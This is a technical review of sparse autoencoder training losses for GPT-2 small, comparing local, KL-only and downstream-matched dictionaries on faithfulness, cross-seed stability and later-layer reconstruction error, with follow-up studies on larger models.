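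Lee and Heimersheim found that, at layer 6, the network responds less strongly to the latents of a dictionary trained with the KL-only loss than to those of a local dictionary. We might have expected a stronger response, because Braun and colleagues designed the KL-only loss to find latents that matter to the network's predictions.

For each of about two million tokens, they picked a live latent that was not active anywhere in the text. They added its direction to the original activation, at lengths from 0 to 101, ran the rest of the network and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction. As baselines, they used uniformly random directions and the difference between two random vectors drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The second baseline is more realistic because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

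All the dictionaries' latents changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. But among dictionaries with an L0 of about 30, the KL-only latents had the least effect. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that this is because the KL-only directions are spread more evenly through the space, and so behave more like uniformly random ones. Their explanation fits Braun and colleagues' finding that the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.166 lower for the KL-only dictionary than for the local one.

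I don't think the experiment is enough to show that training on the output failed to find what matters. Lee and Heimersheim themselves warn that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison.

The KL-only dictionary in this test (L0 27.5) raises cross-entropy by about 0.145, while a local dictionary raises it by 0.228 even with an L0 of 42.8. Lee and Heimersheim found that, for every kind of dictionary, latents from sparser dictionaries had more effect. A local dictionary that predicts as well as the KL-only one has an L0 of about 69, so its latents should have less effect than the local latents in the test, and the gap would shrink or might even disappear.

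A latent's influence also depends on the length of the stream. Lee and Heimersheim added each direction to a full-length activation, but a KL-only latent is normally added to a stream that the dictionary has shortened to about 31% of its full length. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a vector of length 100 by about 6 degrees and a vector of length 31 by about 18 degrees. After normalisation, the same latent has roughly three times as much influence in the spliced network as in the original.

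This supports the dictionary's efficiency but makes it somewhat less useful as an explanation. If its latents have their full effect only in the shortened stream, they describe the spliced network more than GPT-2 small. The loss also depends on the whole reconstruction, so a latent can reduce it by cancelling part of another latent or part of what the next block adds.

Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations from their original values towards each dictionary's reconstruction and beyond it. For local dictionaries, the output changed about as much as it did for the realistic random baseline. For KL-only dictionaries, the change was very small at first, then rose sharply once the activations had moved a distance of about 50.

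We would expect the flat part from a dictionary whose errors are large but have little effect on the output. Shrinkage may also explain the sharp rise. When a reconstruction is much too short, its error points largely against the original activation, so moving in that direction mostly shortens the activation. Normalisation cancels this shortening until little of the original is left. If shrinkage is the explanation, the random baseline isn't a close match for these errors, because it doesn't subtract the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions which do subtract it change the output more.

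### The reply to Goodhart's law

In their reply to the Goodhart objection, Braun and colleagues named three quantities worth optimising as proxies for the performance explained: the cross-entropy difference, the KL divergence and the downstream reconstruction error. Their own results show that the downstream error must measure something besides performance, because the two dictionaries in the layer-6 pair have the same cross-entropy increase but very different downstream errors.

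The results also show that the output test is weaker evidence about the reconstruction when it is the training target, as the Goodhart objection predicts. A local dictionary gets no information about the output during training, so if splicing in its reconstruction preserves the predictions, the most likely reason is that the reconstruction has kept what the later layers need. A KL-only dictionary could have achieved the same score in other ways, and in GPT-2 small it did so with much shorter vectors that point in different directions.

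On performance itself the reply holds up better. The gain appears on text that the dictionaries weren't trained on, and there is some sign of it in a separate test of grammar. Braun and colleagues gave the spliced networks sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The athletes that the managers like do". They used four sentence patterns with 1,000 examples each, and measured how strongly the network preferred the correct verb:

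$$\text{score} = \frac{m(\text{spliced}) - m(\text{ablated})}{m(\text{original}) - m(\text{ablated})}$$

Here m is the average difference between the scores (logits) of the correct and incorrect verb, and "ablated" means the whole residual stream has been knocked out. A score of 100% means the splice leaves the average preference unchanged. Braun and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it is another measure of the output and doesn't test whether the network reaches its answer by the same steps.

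They found no clear pattern and called the results inconclusive. Still, at similar L0, the KL-only dictionary is closer to 100% in 8 of the 12 combinations of layer and sentence pattern. At similar cross-entropy increases, it is closer in 6. This is about what we would expect from the cross-entropy results, although twelve noisy comparisons can't establish much. On the most difficult pattern at layer 10, in which a relative clause separates subject and verb, the local dictionary scored 68.6% and the KL-only one 89.1% at similar L0.

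Braun and colleagues then kept only the latents with the largest effect on the task and fixed all the others at their average values. At layer 6, the KL-only dictionary reached a high score with comparatively few latents. This helps someone who wants a short list of what drives a prediction, but a dictionary that merges several of the network's steps into one latent would also score well.

This doesn't prove that GPT-2 small computes its predictions differently when a KL-only dictionary is in place. Braun and colleagues say only that the altered activations potentially allow different computations, and some of the differences may lie in directions that no later layer uses. But they do show that we can't tell from the output loss whether the computation has changed.

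### Repetitions on larger models

Braun and colleagues reported the GPT-2 results in a preprint in May 2024, and Lee and Heimersheim reported theirs that October. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and researchers have since repeated parts of the work on models roughly ten to twenty times as large.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained KL-only and local dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Both kept the 64 most active latents for each token. On Gemma, the local dictionary took 59 hours to bring the spliced network's cross-entropy down to 2.60, and the KL-only dictionary took 37. The KL-only dictionary reached 2.57 after 243 hours, while the local one never reached 2.59. On Llama, the KL-only dictionary reached 2.67 after 213 hours, and the local one never reached 2.73.

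So the gain in predictions carries over to larger models. On Gemma, the KL-only dictionary reached 2.60 sooner, although each of its training steps takes more compute. But these experiments don't show whether the later activations were off-path, because Chen and colleagues measured the distance from the original activations only for a different method, which adapts the network to a finished local dictionary.

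*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives more direct evidence of a drawback. Karvonen took a finished local dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and trained it further on 25 million tokens, once with the KL divergence alone and once with the squared error added. The two versions had almost the same validation loss, but training on the KL divergence alone gave a significantly worse squared error. Karvonen's explanation is that several plausible paths of activations through the model lead to similar predictions.

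This dictionary used a fixed 80 latents per token and had no L1 penalty. The worse reconstruction therefore can't be due to that penalty, which favors short vectors and may still have caused much of the shrinkage in GPT-2 small. However, Karvonen measured the squared error at the dictionary's own layer, and a large error there can leave the later layers almost unaffected. Karvonen also trained dictionaries on the output from the start, but their loss included the squared error throughout, so they don't show how training on the output alone affects later layers either.

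## Training the same dictionary twice: do the latents come back?

If many different reconstructions give nearly the same output, two KL-only dictionaries trained from different starting points may end up with different latents. Braun and colleagues checked this at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by training each type of dictionary again with a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The second KL-only dictionary performed as well as the first, but its latents were quite different.

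### The cross-seed test

In these experiments the seed determines both the dictionary's initial weights and the sample of text it trains on. For each latent in one dictionary, Braun and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between its direction and that of every latent in the other, and kept the highest value. A value of 1 means that the other dictionary contains the same direction. Chance alone gives a value above zero, because the highest of thousands of random similarities is almost always positive. For a random direction and 22,000 random candidates in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.15.

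The test compared the latents that three types of dictionary learned under two seeds: local and KL-only dictionaries with matching cross-entropy increases, and a downstream-matched dictionary, whose loss also penalises changes to the activations of later layers. The local and downstream-matched dictionaries learned similar latents under both seeds, but the KL-only dictionaries did not. Changing the seed made little difference to L0 or to the cross-entropy increase for any of the three types.

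Braun and colleagues infer that many different sets of KL-only latents produce the same output distribution by different paths through the network. The two-unit network shows why this is possible.

The test supports the claim about latents better than the claim about paths. Later layers receive only the reconstruction, which is the sum of the active latents, and two dictionaries can produce the same sum from different latents. The downstream errors show that a KL-only dictionary alters the activations in later layers, but a second dictionary trained the same way could alter them in the same way. Running both dictionaries on the same text and comparing the resulting activations at layer 9, for example, would show whether it does.

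### Do only the output directions vary?

The latents' directions could also differ in ways that have no effect. Suppose two latents share a component u that the later layers use, and each also has a component n that no later layer reads. If u, n₁ and n₂ have length one and are at right angles to each other, then

$$d_i = \frac{u + c\,n_i}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}, \qquad \cos(d_1, d_2) = \frac{1}{1+c^2}$$

With c = 1 the similarity is only 0.5, even though the two latents have exactly the same effect on the output. The sparsity penalty discourages the unread components, because with them each latent needs an activation 1.41 times as large to have the same effect, but it may not remove them completely.

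A reader raised a similar possibility in the paper's online discussion. They expected the decoder directions to vary a lot, because moving an activation in most directions hardly changes the loss, but thought the encoder directions, which help determine when a latent fires, might still agree. If so, a KL-only dictionary would at least reliably identify which properties of the text matter for the output. One of the researchers replied that they didn't find this intuitive.

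The reader later checked the original claim, leaving out latents that had fired fewer than ten times. Besides comparing encoder directions, they measured the Jaccard similarity of the tokens on which latents fire. This is the number of tokens that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. If two latents each fire on 100 tokens and share 50 of them, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The KL-only dictionaries had much lower Jaccard similarity across seeds than the other types. Comparing encoder directions didn't make them look more consistent either, and the reader concluded that the claim was correct.

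This check is informal, but it rules out unread components in the decoder as the main reason for the disagreement, because they wouldn't change which tokens a latent fires on. The Jaccard result is also more informative than the encoder comparison, since two encoder directions can differ along dimensions in which real activations barely vary and still respond to the same tokens.

### Harder optimisation or too little training

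The KL-only loss might be harder to optimise, so that each run gets stuck at a different solution. The layer 2 results hint at this. The downstream-matched dictionary had fewer active latents than the KL-only one (17.9 against 18.6), fewer live ones (15,000 against 20,000) and a slightly smaller cross-entropy increase (0.039 against 0.043). KL-only training could in principle have reached that dictionary too, so it may have missed a better solution. We can't be sure, because the loss penalises the latents' total activation rather than how many are active.

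Large gradients alone don't seem to prevent latents from coming back when a dictionary is trained again. The downstream-matched dictionary's latents did come back, even though its average gradient norm at layer 6 was 3.27, compared with 0.59 for the KL-only dictionary and 0.12 for the local one.

Undertraining is harder to rule out. Local dictionaries hardly improved after 200,000 training samples, but KL-only dictionaries were still improving at 800,000, twice as many as Braun and colleagues used in their main experiments. Similar losses also don't show that the latents have stopped changing. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained ordinary dictionaries on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Their reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

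Training two KL-only dictionaries for much longer would help separate these explanations. Their latents should become more alike if the dictionaries were undertrained, but extra training should make little difference if the loss doesn't distinguish between the alternatives.

### The dispute over the similarity measure

The same reader also criticised how Braun and colleagues matched latents. Taking the highest similarity for each latent lets several latents in one dictionary match the same latent in the other, and the result can depend on which dictionary comes first.

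Suppose dictionary A has four nearly identical latents and one unrelated one. Dictionary B has one latent in the same direction as A's four, and four others at right angles to everything in A. Four of A's five latents have a close match in B, so the average best-match similarity from A to B is about 0.8. Only one of B's latents has a close match in A, so the average from B to A is about 0.2. Matching the latents one to one also gives about 0.2.

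One of the researchers agreed that they count some latents more than once, but said it wasn't obvious that this was wrong for a single summary number. The researcher also agreed that one number leaves out a lot of useful geometry. The reader had meanwhile compared the three types of dictionary with each other, using one-to-one matching on the first 10,000 latents, and found the same overall pattern as the paper.

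The asymmetry matters most when the two dictionaries are of different types. Dictionaries from the same procedure should be about equally clustered, so swapping them shouldn't change much. Counting the same partner more than once could still favour the local dictionaries, because their latents lie closer together than in the KL-only ones. A latent in a crowded region has more chances of being matched to a similar direction that isn't its real counterpart.

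Later work suggests that this bias is small, at least for ordinary dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the two ways of matching gave the same value for the vast majority of latents. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a latent and its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, where we would expect false matches to be most common.

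### How stable are ordinary dictionaries?

Braun and colleagues' local dictionaries agreed well across seeds, but many ordinary dictionaries don't. Several groups have since measured this agreement, mostly on GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of open language models. The largest study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 dictionaries in its main experiment. In the table, "top-k" dictionaries keep only the k most active latents for each token.

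| Study | Model | Dictionary | Latents that came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Top-k, 32,768 latents | 42%, between two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Top-k, 131,000 latents | 30%, between two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | L1 penalty, 16,384 latents | 76–81%, in at least 95% of other runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | Top-k (k = 64), 16,384 latents | 52%, in at least 95% of other runs |
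| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Top-k (k = 64), 8,192 latents | 64%, in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Top-k (k = 256), 8,192 latents | 3.4%, in both other runs |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. All three groups count latents as matching at a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows their directions to be about 46 degrees apart, but Paulo and Belrose also require it of the encoder directions. All three groups gave every run the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes the latents easier to match. Braun and colleagues changed the data too, so their test was stricter in this respect.

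Braun and colleagues used an L1 penalty on GPT-2, which is the most favourable case in the table, so we shouldn't assume that local dictionaries for other models are as stable, especially top-k ones. Paulo and Belrose suggest in the 2026 version of their paper that the top-k rule may reduce stability because it is discontinuous. L1 dictionaries are more stable but reconstruct activations less accurately. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an L1 dictionary with about 62 active latents explained 83% of the variance, while a top-k dictionary with 64 explained 89%.

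Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents with top-k dictionaries on Pythia-160M, after choosing the training settings that gave the most agreement. The average ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Unlike the other groups, they found L1 dictionaries less consistent than top-k ones, partly because many rarely active latents pulled down the L1 average.

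The latents that fail to return also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable and unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones because these fire less often. Removing the stable latents still damaged the predictions much more. The researchers also found that the unstable latents of different runs span largely the same subspaces, as if they were different sets of axes for the same region.

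KL-only dictionaries from different runs may also share subspaces in this way, which would make them more similar than their individual latents are. But their instability is unlikely to be confined to unimportant latents. If most latents change from run to run while the predictions stay the same, at least some of the latents that the predictions depend on must be changing.

Two latents with closely matching decoder directions can still affect a model's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on image models by removing a latent, separately removing its match from another run, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the original latent. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary's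 size. When Li kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoders among the latents, the decoder directions still matched perfectly, but no pair passed. Li could predict most results correctly by checking whether a pair's encoder and decoder directions both agreed closely.

### Agreement between runs and faithfulness

Training a KL-only dictionary a second time at layer 6 of GPT-2 small would produce a different list of latents with the same loss. The loss therefore can't justify presenting either list as *the* features the model uses at that layer. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) accordingly treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering any true set of features.

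Dictionaries can differ between runs even when many of their latents are right. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with 160 latents on it. The best 80 latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but whole dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, each run had some left over, and the leftover latents varied from run to run.

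Stability across training runs is evidence that a dictionary has found something in the activations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automatically generated explanations of the latents could still score well. But agreement between runs can also come from the training procedure. Liu found that resetting dead latents briefly raised the similarity between runs to 0.888, before it fell below the level reached without resetting.

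A dictionary can also capture real structure that the network doesn't use. In the earlier "is" and "are" example, local dictionaries with a single latent would agree perfectly from run to run, but they would all keep the component that the network ignores.

A KL-only dictionary could also be stable and wrong. In the two-unit network, if training continued long enough for the sparsity penalty to determine which latent the dictionary learns, every run would produce the same latent and reconstruct (1, 1) instead of the network's actual activations, (2, 0).

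## Adding a penalty on later layers

Different activations in later layers can lead to the same predictions, so a loss on the output alone doesn't distinguish the network's own activations from altered ones. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another type of dictionary with an added penalty for differences between the spliced network's activations and the original's at every later layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, this downstream-matched dictionary kept later activations about as close to the originals as a local dictionary did, with roughly half as many active latents.

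### The loss and its weights

For a dictionary at layer l of a network with L layers, the loss is

$$L_{\text{matched}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y) + \phi\,\lVert z\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

This loss keeps the KL divergence and the sparsity penalty from the KL-only loss and adds a sum. For each later layer k, the sum includes the squared distance between the spliced network's activation and the original network's activation at that layer on the same text. The factor in front of the sum divides the weight β evenly among the later layers.

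The sum starts at l + 1, so it leaves out the dictionary's own layer. Braun and colleagues did this on purpose, to let the dictionary "clear out" latents that the network doesn't use. They also warn that matching the later layers may encourage the dictionary to learn latents that matter less for the predictions.

The extra term adds almost no computation, because a KL-only training step already runs all the later layers of both networks. Training took between 4 and 8 minutes longer than with the KL-only loss, on runs of more than ten hours.

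The researchers multiplied the KL divergence by 0.5. They set β to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but to only 0.05 at layer 10, so the later activations count fifty times less relative to the predictions at layer 10 than at the other two. This difference matters when comparing layers. They say they "did not iterate heavily on loss function design" and that other weights would probably work better. They suggest giving each later layer its own weight, or adding the error at the dictionary's own layer after all.

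### Results on GPT-2 small

These are the downstream-matched dictionaries that Braun and colleagues paired with local and KL-only ones of similar cross-entropy increase:

| Layer | β | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy increase | Norm ratio, first position | Norm ratio, other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
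| 10 | 0.05 | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The layer-6 dictionary is more efficient than its local counterpart on every measure. The local dictionary uses 69.4 active latents and 26,000 live ones, yet raises cross-entropy by more (0.144). It reconstructs activations better at layer 6 itself, as expected, since only its loss includes that layer. In later layers the two dictionaries have very similar errors, while the KL-only dictionary's errors are much larger. Layers 2 and 10 show the same pattern. The pattern also holds after normalising the activations, so differences in their length don't fully explain it.

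The downstream-matched dictionary's latents also resemble the local dictionary's latents much more than the KL-only dictionary's do, and they reappear when training is repeated with a new random seed. Many have a close counterpart in the local dictionary, but a separate group points in quite different directions.

The penalty only partly fixes the problem, however. Past the first position, the reconstructions at layer 6 have 56% of the original length. Even if their direction were perfect, their short length alone would give an error of (1 − 0.56)², or 19% of the original's squared length, compared with less than 1% for the local dictionary and 48% for the KL-only one. At layer 10 the figure is 46%. The directions aren't clearly better than the KL-only dictionary's either. Measured at the splice, they are somewhat closer to the original at layer 6 and somewhat further from it at layer 10.

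The layer-10 dictionary is also less efficient than the KL-only one, which has as many live latents but activates fewer of them (62.3) and increases cross-entropy less (0.131). So at this layer, keeping the later activations closer to the original made the predictions slightly worse.

The first position behaves differently from the rest. Its reconstruction has almost exactly the right length at layers 6 and 10, but only 14% of the right length at layer 2. This may be because the network hasn't finished building the very large activation at that position by layer 2. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) attributes such activations to early feed-forward layers. If one of those layers comes after the splice, it can still produce the large activation, because normalisation removes the error in its input's length. The later streams would then match the original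 ones even though the dictionary's output doesn't.

### Does the extra term improve the predictions?

In the paper's online discussion, a reader was puzzled that the downstream-matched dictionaries at layers 2 and 6 increased cross-entropy less than KL-only dictionaries of the same size. We would expect the opposite, because the KL-only loss targets the predictions more directly. The reader wondered whether KL-only training is harder or less stable, or whether KL divergence and cross-entropy give different results here.

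One of the researchers replied that the downstream-matched dictionaries also do better on KL divergence at layer 2, so the intermediate errors might help training a little. But the researcher wouldn't have been surprised if better training settings removed the difference, since the team had tuned them mainly for local dictionaries.

At layer 6, the advantage of the downstream-matched dictionary is in its number of live latents. It has 15,000, compared with 22,000 for the KL-only dictionary with a similar cross-entropy increase. But when the dictionaries have a similar number of *active* latents, the KL-only one predicts better, with a cross-entropy increase of 0.099 at an L0 of 39.7.

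Gradient size may explain that advantage, since larger gradients tend to come with fewer live latents. At layers 2 and 6, the downstream-matched dictionaries had gradients around six times as large as those of the KL-only dictionaries, and fewer live latents. At layer 10, where β is small, the downstream-matched dictionaries had smaller gradients (0.24 against 0.64) and the same number of live latents. All three layers fit this explanation, but three are too few to prove it.

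At layer 2, the downstream-matched dictionary does slightly better even at equal L0, perhaps because KL-only training missed a better solution. The error at the next layer passes back through only one block to reach the dictionary, while the KL divergence passes through ten, so the next-layer error might be a more useful signal early in training.

### Are the latents easier to interpret?

Braun and colleagues tested this with an automated score. They randomly chose about 200 latents from each dictionary. For each latent, they gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, the five texts that activated the latent most and asked it to explain the latent. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict how strongly the latent activates on 20 other texts from among those that activate it most. The score measures how accurate these predictions are.

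The table gives the downstream-matched dictionary's average score minus the local dictionary's:

| Layer | Difference at similar L0 | Difference at similar cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (p = 0.61) | 0.08 (p = 0.006) |
| 6 | −0.01 (p = 0.71) | 0.10 (p < 0.001) |
| 10 | 0.03 (p = 0.33) | 0.02 (p = 0.41) |

At layer 6, both columns use the same downstream-matched dictionary. Only the local dictionary changes, from 42.8 active latents to 69.4. The gain of 0.10 therefore seems to come from comparing the downstream-matched dictionary with a less sparse one. This is still a benefit, because someone who needs a certain quality of prediction can get it from latents that are easier to explain. But the results don't suggest that matching later layers makes latents more interpretable in any other way. At layer 10, even sparsity made no clear difference, although the number of active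 latents in the local dictionary rose from 74.9 to 162.7.

The researchers also mapped the latents of both layer-6 dictionaries in two dimensions, placing latents with similar directions close together, and examined the latents in several regions. In one region, the latents respond to "by" or "from". Those in the downstream-matched dictionary fire in a broad range of contexts, while the local dictionary has separate latents for phrases like "led by", "killed by" and "step-by-step". The downstream-matched dictionary therefore appears to have less feature splitting.

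The number of latents in each region only partly supports this. The downstream-matched dictionary has about 58% as many live latents as the local one, so we would expect about that ratio in any region of the map. The region for "by" has 20 latents in the downstream-matched dictionary and 31 in the local one (65%), and a similar region for "at" has 11 and 19 (58%), so both are close to the expected ratio.

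In two other regions, the local dictionary has many more latents than the downstream-matched one. Latents in the first region fire where a new idea is about to start and promote words like "Moreover" or "Finally". The local dictionary has 67 of these, including one for technical writing and another for baking recipes, while the downstream-matched dictionary has only 3. The second region seems to hold latents that fire late in a text regardless of its content, with 91 in the local dictionary and 18 in the downstream-matched one. The downstream-matched dictionary has more latents for the marker that separates documents, however, with 48 compared to the local dictionary's 2.

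The scores and the map show what text a latent responds to, but they don't test whether the network uses the latent. A latent can respond to a clear pattern that plays no part in the network's computation.

### The grammar tests

The subject–verb tests come closer to measuring use, but they were inconclusive for this type of dictionary as well. The downstream-matched dictionaries preserved the preference for the correct verb better than the local ones in 5 of the 12 combinations of layer and sentence pattern, whether I compare dictionaries with similar cross-entropy increases or with similar L0. Their worst score was 79.2%, at layer 6 on sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", where the local and KL-only dictionaries all scored at least 93%. So a dictionary can do well on average over web text, keep the later activations fairly close to the original, and still lose a noticeable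 part of what is needed for one grammatical task.

When Braun and colleagues kept only the latents with the largest effect on the task, the downstream-matched dictionary needed about as many latents as the local one to reach a high score, while the KL-only dictionary needed fewer. All three had a similar L0, so sparsity doesn't explain the difference.

The penalty on later layers may have added latents that help match activations but matter less for the task, which is the drawback the researchers had warned about. Alternatively, the KL-only dictionary may have needed so few latents because it merged features that the network keeps apart, as in the French and German example, and the penalty may have prevented this. In that case, the longer list of latents would be more accurate. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

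### What an exact match would establish

Braun and colleagues say that a low downstream error means the activations take a similar pathway through the network. They don't derive what matching activations in later layers would prove, but we can work out some of it from the structure of a transformer.

Let a be the residual stream at one layer, across all token positions. The next block adds g(a) to it, where g includes the block's normalisation, attention and MLP, so the stream one layer later is a + g(a). Splicing doesn't change the weights, so g is the same function in the original and spliced networks. If both have the same stream at layer 7, they must also have the same stream at layer 8 and at every later layer up to the output. The match has to hold at every position up to the current token, because attention can bring in an error from any earlier position.

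An exact match at the layer just after the dictionary would thus reduce the KL divergence and all the other later-layer errors to zero. Any experiment on the later layers would also give the same result in both networks, including setting v to zero, the test that exposed the bad dictionary in the two-unit network.

A match at layer 9 doesn't imply a match at layers 7 and 8, which is a good reason to start the sum right after the splice. Another reader asked whether the researchers had tried matching only the next layer or the next few. They hadn't explored such variants much, though one of them thought these could very likely perform about as well. Matching the next layer would be enough if the match were exact, but when it is approximate the other terms still matter, because later blocks can amplify a small error.

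We can also ask what an exact match requires of the dictionary's own output. Suppose the reconstruction is a + e, where e is the error. One layer later, the error has become

$$e' = \big(a+e+g(a+e)\big)-\big(a+g(a)\big) = e+g(a+e)-g(a)$$

The error after the block, e′, is zero only if g(a + e) = g(a) − e, so the block has to cancel the error exactly. If e doesn't change the output of g, so that g(a + e) = g(a), then e′ = e and the whole error passes on to the next layer.

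In the two-unit network, the reconstruction (2, −5) gave no error at the next layer because ReLU discarded the −5. A residual connection would carry the −5 forward. The original stream (2, 0) would become (4, 0) one layer later, and the reconstruction (2, −5) would become (4, −5), so the squared error would be 25 both before and after the block.

Some blocks do cancel errors. Take a block that erases the second coordinate of the stream, so that g(a) = (0, −a₂). It turns both (4, 2) and (4, 7) into (4, 0), and the error disappears. But this works only for components that the block erases anyway. More generally, suppose a change in the input never changes g by more than a fraction c of that change. Then

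$$\lVert e'\rVert \ge (1-c)\,\lVert e\rVert$$

With c = 0.2, at least 80% of the error's length remains after one block, and at least 33% remains after five. The blocks of GPT-2 small are not guaranteed to keep c below 1, so this is only an illustration.

Matching the later layers therefore pushes the dictionary towards reconstructing its own layer, even though the loss has no term for that. This limits how freely the dictionary can drop unused latents, because a component that no later block reads still sits in every later stream, and leaving it out adds to the error at each of them. The dictionary can drop such a component without adding much to the loss only if the component is small, a later block erases it, or β is low. At layer 10, where β was very low, the dictionary left out a large component that the network hardly uses.

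This probably explains why the downstream-matched latents resemble the local ones. At layer 6, the downstream-matched dictionary has a larger error than the local one at the splice, but the two errors are nearly equal in the later layers. Either the later blocks cancel part of the downstream-matched dictionary's error, or the local dictionary's error grows faster. Measuring how each error changes from block to block would show which.

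### Small averages can hide large errors

No trained dictionary reaches an exact match, and we know much less when the match is approximate. Squared error at a later layer still weights components by their variance rather than their use, so in the "is" and "are" example it would favour the unused component, just as the local loss does. The KL term is what protects small but important components.

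The very large activation at the first position can also dominate the average, even when the dictionary reconstructs it well. At layer 6, where its length is about 3,000, a reconstruction with 99% of that length has a squared error of at least 30², or 900. Correcting this last 1% would reduce the total error by more than restoring a missing component of length 5 at each of thirty other positions (30 × 25 = 750). The same imbalance appeared at layer 10 when β was fifty times smaller: the reconstruction still had 99% of the proper length at the first position, but 32% at the others.

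Delisle and Tan measured how much such activations distort the usual scores. In many language models, they make the stream vary far more along one direction than along all the others together. Let w be that direction's share of the total variance. Dictionaries reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so nearly all their error lies elsewhere, and

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

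In GPT-2, w is 0.97, so the overall score understates the error in everything else by a factor of about 33. A dictionary that explained 99.6% of the total variance left roughly 14% of the variance in everything else unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model from Alibaba, a dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance and left 33% of the variance in everything else unexplained.

They studied dictionaries at a single layer, but the same arithmetic applies to a later-layer error computed on raw activations. So two dictionaries with nearly equal downstream errors could differ a good deal in the smaller components. The comparison after normalisation is more reassuring because it gives the first position no more weight than any other, but explained variance still gives most weight to the directions that vary most.

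### Matching states and naming latents

In his August 2025 note on mechanistic faithfulness, Olah gives a more general argument for matching intermediate states. Many algorithms can sort a list, so we can't tell from the sorted list which one produced it. But if two sorting algorithms have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. He applies this to transcoders that each replace a single step and have to predict the network's true activations after it. This makes it hard for them to compute the result in a different way.

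A transcoder can still match a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. In his own example, a transcoder matched the output of a single layer but handled one frequent input with a latent that has no counterpart in that layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives a stronger example, in which a transcoder matched the outputs of both layers of a network but skipped the step between them.

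A downstream-matched dictionary has an advantage over these transcoders because the original blocks still do all the computing after the splice, so an exact match at every later layer would rule out a different computation there. It would not establish which latents the dictionary should use, since different sets of latents can have the same sum. The vector (1, 1) could be one latent along the diagonal with an activation of 1.41, or two latents along the axes with activations of 1 each. The later activations are identical in both cases, so no penalty on them can show whether the network works with one variable or two. The L1 penalty favors the single latent (1.41 against 2), whatever the network does.

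Olah regards this as a milder problem for dictionaries that describe activations than for transcoders. If the latents are interpretable and add up to the right activations, they correctly describe what those activations contain, even if the network's computation is hard to follow in those terms. I agree about the contents, but researchers also remove latents to find out which ones the network depends on, and the choice of latents can mislead them when they do.

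Delisle and Tan trained several top-k dictionaries on GPT-2 and ranked the latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. Removing a single latent could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 17%. Yet on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a dictionary from another run. Most of them helped rebuild the one dominant direction. Each run split that direction among different latents, whose remaining components cancelled out. Removing one latent broke the cancellation, which caused nearly all the damage. The latents were important to the spliced network but were not variables of GPT-2.

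Adding an L1 penalty largely fixed the instability. The share of the top 50 latents that came back rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Braun and colleagues used an L1 penalty throughout, so their dictionaries are probably more stable. But the experiment also shows that dictionaries with nearly the same reconstruction error can differ almost completely in their most important latents.

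### Later work with similar losses

The follow-up studies of 2025 left out the penalty on later layers. Chen and colleagues used only the KL divergence for their end-to-end dictionaries. Karvonen added the squared error at the dictionary's own layer instead. Karvonen also describes the 2024 method as training on both KL divergence and squared error, which is true only of the downstream-matched dictionaries. No later study seems to have trained a single dictionary on exactly the downstream-matched loss.

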